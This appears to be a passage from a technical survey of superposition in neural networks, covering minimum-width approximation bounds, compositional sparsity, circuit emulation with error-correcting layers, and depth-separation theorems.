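Even with 2k dimensions, badly chosen directions can fail to separate inputs with k active features, even if the directions look well spread. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* describes a family of codes that combine the coordinate axes with the directions of a Fourier transform. The smallest useful case has eight directions in four dimensions. Two of the Fourier directions are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), and their sum is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is also the sum of the first and third axes. Two different pairs of active features therefore produce the same four activations. In 10,000 dimensions, the same construction gives two different sets of 100 active features the same activations, whereas typical random directions would separate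 any inputs with up to 5,000 active features.

If each sparse input has a distinct code, a deep network can use the codes to compute any continuous function of the inputs. Hanin and Sellke's upper bound on the required width holds on every compact set, including the set of codes. With 2k code dimensions and one output, the bound is 2k + 1, whatever the number of features. For k = 10 active features, this is a width of 21 neurons.

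However, the depth can be enormous. Their bound on it grows as the (2k + 1)-th power of the ratio of the set's diameter to the smallest distance over which the function changes appreciably. If that ratio is 100 and k = 10, the bound is about 10⁴² layers.

Narrow layers may not suffice even when the inputs form a thin set. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) studies two linked rings in three-dimensional space. Each ring is one-dimensional, but no ReLU network of width 3 can make the rings linearly separable, however deep it is. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values of a coordinate, so it can't pass one ring through the other without making them touch. A fourth dimension removes this obstacle. Some functions on thin sets may therefore need the extra neuron in 2k + 1.

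Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also remove the obstacle that Ren and Lim describe. For example, x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which folds the space and can therefore unlink the rings. Hanin and Sellke note that a width of 1 is enough for universal approximation if every layer also receives the network's original inputs. The width-1 result doesn't apply directly to superposition in a transformer, because the skip connections there carry forward only the narrow vector of activations.

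### Approximate and coded outputs

The requirement of one neuron per output comes from the last hidden layer. If a network has m′ outputs but only m′ − 1 neurons in that layer, all its output vectors lie in an (m′ − 1)-dimensional plane. Park and colleagues use a target function whose values include the m′ + 1 corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. No such plane contains all the corners, so every narrower network has at least some fixed positive error.

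This error can be tiny. For ten outputs, the proof guarantees only that the root-mean-square error is at least about 7 × 10⁻⁷. For sparse binary outputs, we can also find an upper bound on the error from removing a neuron. If at most k of the m′ outputs are 1, we can shift all of them by the same small amount so that their sum is always k/2. The shifted outputs lie in an (m′ − 1)-dimensional plane, and each differs from its original value by at most k/(2m′). With a million outputs, at most two of them active, removing one neuron causes an error of at most one in a million in each output.

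Bounds on approximate rank show that layers can be much narrower when the error tolerance is fixed. Universal approximation requires networks of the same width to reach every smaller error too, which takes nearly as many dimensions as there are outputs.

A layer that passes its results on in coded form does not need a separate neuron for each one, even if the results must be exact. Adler and Shavit's construction encodes m′ ANDs in a vector of order √m′ log m′ neurons. The output dimension in the minimum-width theorems is then the length of this vector, not the number of ANDs it encodes.

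### Sparsity of structure and sparsity of activity

The total size a network needs also grows with the number of inputs, m. Approximating general functions with r derivatives to within an error of ε takes about ε^(−m/r) neurons in one hidden layer, which is exponential in m. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, Hrushikesh Mhaskar showed in 1996 that networks with one hidden layer achieve the best possible rate for these functions. Extra depth can improve the exponent, but the exponent remains proportional to m.

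Functions built from simpler parts can avoid this growth. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse*, use binary trees as an example. A function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two, using seven two-input functions in total. Suppose each two-input function has two derivatives, ε = 0.01 and all constants are 1. A general function of eight inputs then takes about 10⁸ neurons, while a network that follows the tree takes about 100 for each two-input function, or 700 in total.

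*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, calls a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many parts, each with at most a constant number of inputs. The paper proves a 2024 conjecture by Tomaso Poggio and Maia Fraser that every efficiently computable function has this property. For Boolean functions, the result is close to a standard fact about circuits, since an efficient computation can be written as a circuit of polynomially many small gates. The property is too broad to settle questions about superposition, because a list of m′ ANDs is compositionally sparse whether computing it takes m′ neurons or √m′.

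Compositional sparsity is a property of a function's structure, while superposition depends on inputs in which few features are active at once. For example, the ANDs of separate pairs of features are compositionally very sparse, but on dense inputs a layer still needs one neuron per AND to make them all readable.

Sparse activity can also reduce the network size needed to approximate a function. *Enhanced Expressive Power and Fast Training of Neural Networks by Random Projections* (2018) considers functions that change at a limited rate and whose inputs have m features, at most k of them nonzero. About n · n! · ε^(−n) neurons are enough to approximate such a function with error ε, where n is of order k log(m/k) instead of m. The proof extends the function from the sparse inputs to a full space without increasing its maximum rate of change. For a million features with ten active, n is about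 115 if the hidden constant is 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is still more than 10³⁰⁵ neurons.

For smoother functions, *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (2026) gives a bound in which the power of 1/ε depends on k, not m. But the constant in front contains a factor of 2^m, so the bound is useful only when the number of features is small. The superposition constructions can be so much smaller because they compute only particular simple functions, such as ANDs, whereas these rates must hold for every sufficiently smooth function of the active features.

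## Can depth replace width?

In universal approximation theory, a network 21 neurons wide can be enough, but it may need 10⁴² layers. A network that computes a chosen list of ANDs can trade width for depth with far fewer layers. By the inequality L · d² · b ≥ log₂(m′!), a network with 4-bit weights that can output a million ANDs in any order needs at least about 2,150 neurons if it has one layer, but only about 215 per layer if it has 100. The deeper network is narrower, but it has the same number of weights, about 4.6 million, and ten times as many neurons in total.

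### Spreading the list over many layers

The inequality can only rule networks out, so it doesn't show that a network with 100 layers of 215 neurons can do the task. Each layer must also carry all the information that later layers use. That requirement is weak here, because if at most one of a million ANDs is true, the activations only have to distinguish a million and one answers, which takes about 20 bits.

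A simple extension of Adler and Shavit's construction achieves most of the exchange when at most two features are active:

1. Divide the m′ ANDs into T blocks of equal size.
2. Carry two codes through every layer, one for the original features and one for the true ANDs found so far. Both codes consist of non-negative numbers, so ReLUs can copy them unchanged.
3. For each block in turn, use a few layers to compute that block's ANDs from the first code, remove the noise, and add the result to the second code.

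A block contains only m′/T ANDs, so computing it takes a width of about √(m′/T) · log m′. Each of the two codes needs about that much width too, because narrower codes would put too much interference into the block's neurons. The total width therefore falls as 1/√T, as the inequality allows, and the number of parameters stays within the same logarithmic factors of the lower bound. If the constants are 1, a million ANDs take about 20,000 neurons per layer in one block, or about 6,000 per layer and several hundred layers in 100 blocks.

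Depth can no longer replace width once the blocks are so small that the codes take up most of the width. If later layers read features with thresholds, a code's width must grow at least logarithmically with the number of features, however many layers the network has.

Width can also replace depth, but much less efficiently. Hänni and colleagues compress a circuit of depth L into one layer. Each output of a circuit of two-input gates depends on at most 2^L inputs (1,024 at depth 10), so it is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2^L features. For fixed L and k, a width of about √m, up to logarithmic factors, makes all these outputs readable, but the required width grows exponentially with L.

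### How errors grow along a chain of layers

The blocks all read the original features, so an error in one block doesn't affect the next. In a deep circuit, each layer reads the previous layer's results, so errors can build up. A neuron that adds g readings, each off by ε, is typically off by about √g · ε if the errors have random signs, and by gε if they all have the same sign. If each layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and rounding would no longer give the right answers.

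Hänni and colleagues prevent this by following every AND layer with a correction layer, which stores the same features in a fresh code:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron.
2. The layer reads every feature from the old code and adds each reading, with the right sign, to the neurons of that feature's new code. Each neuron adds about m/√(dk) readings.
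3. Each neuron's total is rounded by a staircase function to a whole number between −2 and 2. Eight ReLUs produce the staircase, which is flat within 1/3 of each whole number.

If the noise in every total is below 1/3, the staircase removes all of it. The remaining errors arise because two features may share a neuron in the new code. These errors are of order √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the incoming errors.

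The correction works only if the incoming errors are small enough. If the incoming error is ε and k is fixed, the noise in a neuron is about ε√(m/√d), so ε has to be below about d^(1/4)/√m. An AND layer leaves an error of about k/√d, which is within this limit if m is below about d^1.5, or equivalently if d is above about m^(2/3).

The resulting theorem covers any circuit of two-input gates with m gates per layer and a depth L at most polynomial in m. A network of width m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, and depth 2L can emulate any such circuit. The gates need not be ANDs, because every two-input gate can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, their AND and a constant.

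The omitted logarithms matter at realistic sizes. With a million gates per layer, k = 2 and all constants set to 1, the formula gives a width of 40,000. An AND layer would then leave an error of about 0.01 in each reading. Each neuron in the correction layer would add about 3,500 of these readings, and their errors would typically total 0.6, which is too much for the staircase to remove. The factor of k² also increases the width quickly. At k = 10, the formula gives a million neurons per layer, one for each gate.

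The theorem excludes inputs that activate more than k gates in some layer of the circuit. This rules out many circuits with NOT gates, which are active when their inputs are not. The theorem also allows failures on a negligible fraction of the remaining inputs, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. For fixed k, there are only about m^k remaining inputs, so once m is large enough, a negligible fraction of them is less than one input. The allowance for failures therefore matters only if k grows with m.

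The published proof of this theorem is three sentences long, and Shi and colleagues describe it as a sketch with draft supporting material. The missing steps look routine. The single-layer guarantees hold for any activations with accurate enough readings, not just a perfect code, so the layers can be chained. The failure probabilities stay negligible even when summed over polynomially many layers. But nobody has checked the power of k or the hidden logarithmic factors in a full proof.

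Some evidence suggests that trained networks also correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which small changes to the activations of the language model GPT-2 small had little effect on its output, and call this weak evidence for error correction. Borobia and colleagues cite a 2026 study that perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of feature-specific error correction. Neither finding shows that the models use a code like the one in the theorem.

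### Why d^1.5 in one construction and nearly d² in the other?

Adler and Shavit's networks can also form chains, and each network computes about d²/log² d features exactly. At a width of 10,000, d² is 100 million, but with a constant of 1, the logarithms reduce the capacity to about 300,000 ANDs. This is less than d^1.5, which is a million. The exponents therefore describe how the two capacities grow but don't establish which construction is better at practical widths.

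Borobia and colleagues attribute the gap to how each construction passes features on. When there are many more features than neurons, any linear readout has a maximum error of at least roughly 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues' construction keeps its features linearly readable, so its correction layers must tolerate errors of at least that size, which limits m to about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit's construction applies a threshold after every stage, so the limit on linear readouts does not apply to it. Borobia and colleagues stress that d^1.5 is a limit on what Hänni and colleagues' design can guarantee, and that another design might do better.

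They also simulated d² features, with 65,536 random feature directions sharing 256 neurons. A threshold identified up to two active features exactly in at least 95% of trials, while the linear readouts had a typical error of about 0.09. But this experiment tests storage, and exponentially many features can be stored even when they are read linearly, if a fixed error is allowed. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why computation should stop at d^1.5.

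But as Shi and colleagues warn, exactness alone cannot explain the differences between the published widths. The correction layer's staircase is also a set of thresholds, and it restores an exact code as Adler and Shavit's thresholds do.

The codes also differ in length. Suppose one feature is active and each feature's code uses c of the d neurons, with random signs. If c is well below √d, most pairs of codes share no neurons, so most readings of inactive features are exactly 0, but occasionally two codes share one neuron, which causes an error of 1/c. If c is above √d, nearly every reading has an error of about 1/√d. The mean squared error is about 1/d in both cases.

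Each neuron in the next layer adds up about mc/d of these readings. We can estimate the noise by assuming that every reading has the largest error, or by using the mean squared error. The table shows how many features each estimate allows for d = 10,000, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Neurons per code (c) | Largest error of a reading | Features allowed, using the largest error | Features allowed, using the mean squared error |
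|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the proof tracks only the largest error, the best code length is √d and the best capacity is d^1.5, as in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Adler and Shavit use codes of about log m neurons, for which the mean squared error gives a capacity close to d². Borobia and colleagues are therefore right that the d^1.5 limit comes from requiring every linear reading to be accurate. But this requirement affects the design through the code length, and both constructions use thresholds to clean up their results.

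Shi and colleagues point out that the tasks also differ. Adler and Shavit's main theorem allows two active features, which make at most one AND true, so a second layer of ANDs would output only zeros. Useful chains of ANDs need Adler and Shavit's extension to larger k, which multiplies the width by about k2^k log m. At k = 10, k2^k is 10,240, while the corresponding factor in Hänni and colleagues' theorem is 100. The capacity of nearly d² is therefore an advantage when m is large and k is small and fixed.

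### Functions that need depth

In both constructions, the network is a constant factor deeper than the circuit it emulates. Neither paper proves that a shallower network would need to be much larger, though classical results called depth separations prove this for particular functions.

Matus Telgarsky's 2016 example uses a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs compute it as 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½). Applying the function again to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so 20 layers of two neurons each produce 1,048,576 pieces. A single hidden layer of w ReLUs produces at most w + 1 pieces, so it would need over a million neurons to match this. Two hidden layers of w ReLUs each produce at most (w + 1)² pieces, so each would need at least 1,023 neurons. More generally, Telgarsky showed that some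 networks with about n³ layers of constant width cannot be approximated by networks with about n layers unless the shallower networks have a number of neurons exponential in n.

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in the same year that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. Their function depends only on a point's distance from the origin in n-dimensional space. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can compute the sum of the squared coordinates, and the second can apply a function of one variable to that sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron responds to a point's position along a single direction. Eldan and Shamir proved that such a network needs a number of neurons exponential in n to approximate the function beyond a certain accuracy.

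Sparsity removes most of the advantage of depth in Telgarsky's example. On binary inputs, the natural counterpart of his sawtooth function is parity, which alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of active features increases. If at most ten of a million features are active, the count takes only 11 values, and ten ReLUs in one layer can compute its parity. For graded features, applying Eldan and Shamir's theorem to one set of k features gives a lower bound on width that is exponential in k, not in m.

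In 2022 Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir showed that width is easier to replace than depth. A ReLU network whose width is proportional to n can approximate any ReLU network with n inputs, however wide. This requires only about a linear increase in the number of parameters, or a polynomial increase if the weights must stay bounded. Telgarsky's example rules out a similar theorem for replacing depth with width. For a network that receives its features in superposition, n is the length of the code, so depth can replace any hidden width well beyond that length. The blocks of ANDs are a special case in which the number of parameters hardly changes.

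### Why stronger separations are hard to prove

If depth counts the output layer, Eldan and Shamir's theorem separates depth two from depth three. Vardi and Shamir explained in 2020 why similar results for greater constant depths are hard to find. Suppose some function can be approximated by polynomial-size ReLU networks of a constant depth above four, but not by any of depth four. For functions of polynomial size and suitably spread-out inputs, this would imply a new lower bound for threshold circuits:

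1. Rounding each input to O(log n) bits changes the function very little, so the problem becomes one about bits.
2. Vardi and Shamir show that a network of constant depth can be rebuilt with weights of polynomial size at about three times the depth. A threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can then compute its rounded output.
3. If a depth-two threshold circuit of polynomial size could do the same, a depth-four ReLU network could extract the bits of the inputs, run that circuit and combine its output bits. This would contradict the assumption.

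The separation would therefore give a function that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute at some constant depth but not at depth two. Known lower bounds, including the 2026 bound by Chen and colleagues, are far too weak to prove that such a function exists.

Telgarsky's example avoids this barrier because its deeper networks do not have constant depth. In 2021, Vardi, Shamir and two co-authors extended the barrier to networks of growing depth for efficiently computable functions whose rate of change is polynomially bounded. Telgarsky's functions fall outside that class because they are exponentially steep.

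There has been more progress on exact computation, where networks can be any size and the only question is how many layers they need. In 2025 Egor Bakaev and colleagues disproved a conjecture that computing the maximum of n numbers takes about log₂ n hidden layers. They showed that about log₃ n are enough, and that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers.

### Depth on sparse inputs

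For binary features and fixed k, a single hidden layer with one threshold gate per admissible input already has polynomial size, so superposition cannot produce a classical depth separation. Depth can still save a large polynomial factor. With 10,000 features and k = 3, such a layer has about 167 billion gates, while a deep network may need far fewer for a function with a small circuit. Proving that every shallow network must be larger would require a lower bound that depends on depth. Adler and Shavit's bound is only on the number of parameter bits, so it is the same at every depth.

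If k grows with m, larger separations are possible, but they come from the older theory. Any function of k ordinary bits is also a function of inputs with at most k active features, since all the other features can stay at 0. For example, depth-two threshold circuits with small weights need exponentially many gates in k to compute the inner product modulo 2 of two strings of k/2 bits, while depth-three circuits need only polynomially many. This separation holds whether or not the features share neurons. The superposition theorems instead show that a network can simulate a sparse circuit at roughly the same depth with fewer neurons in each layer.
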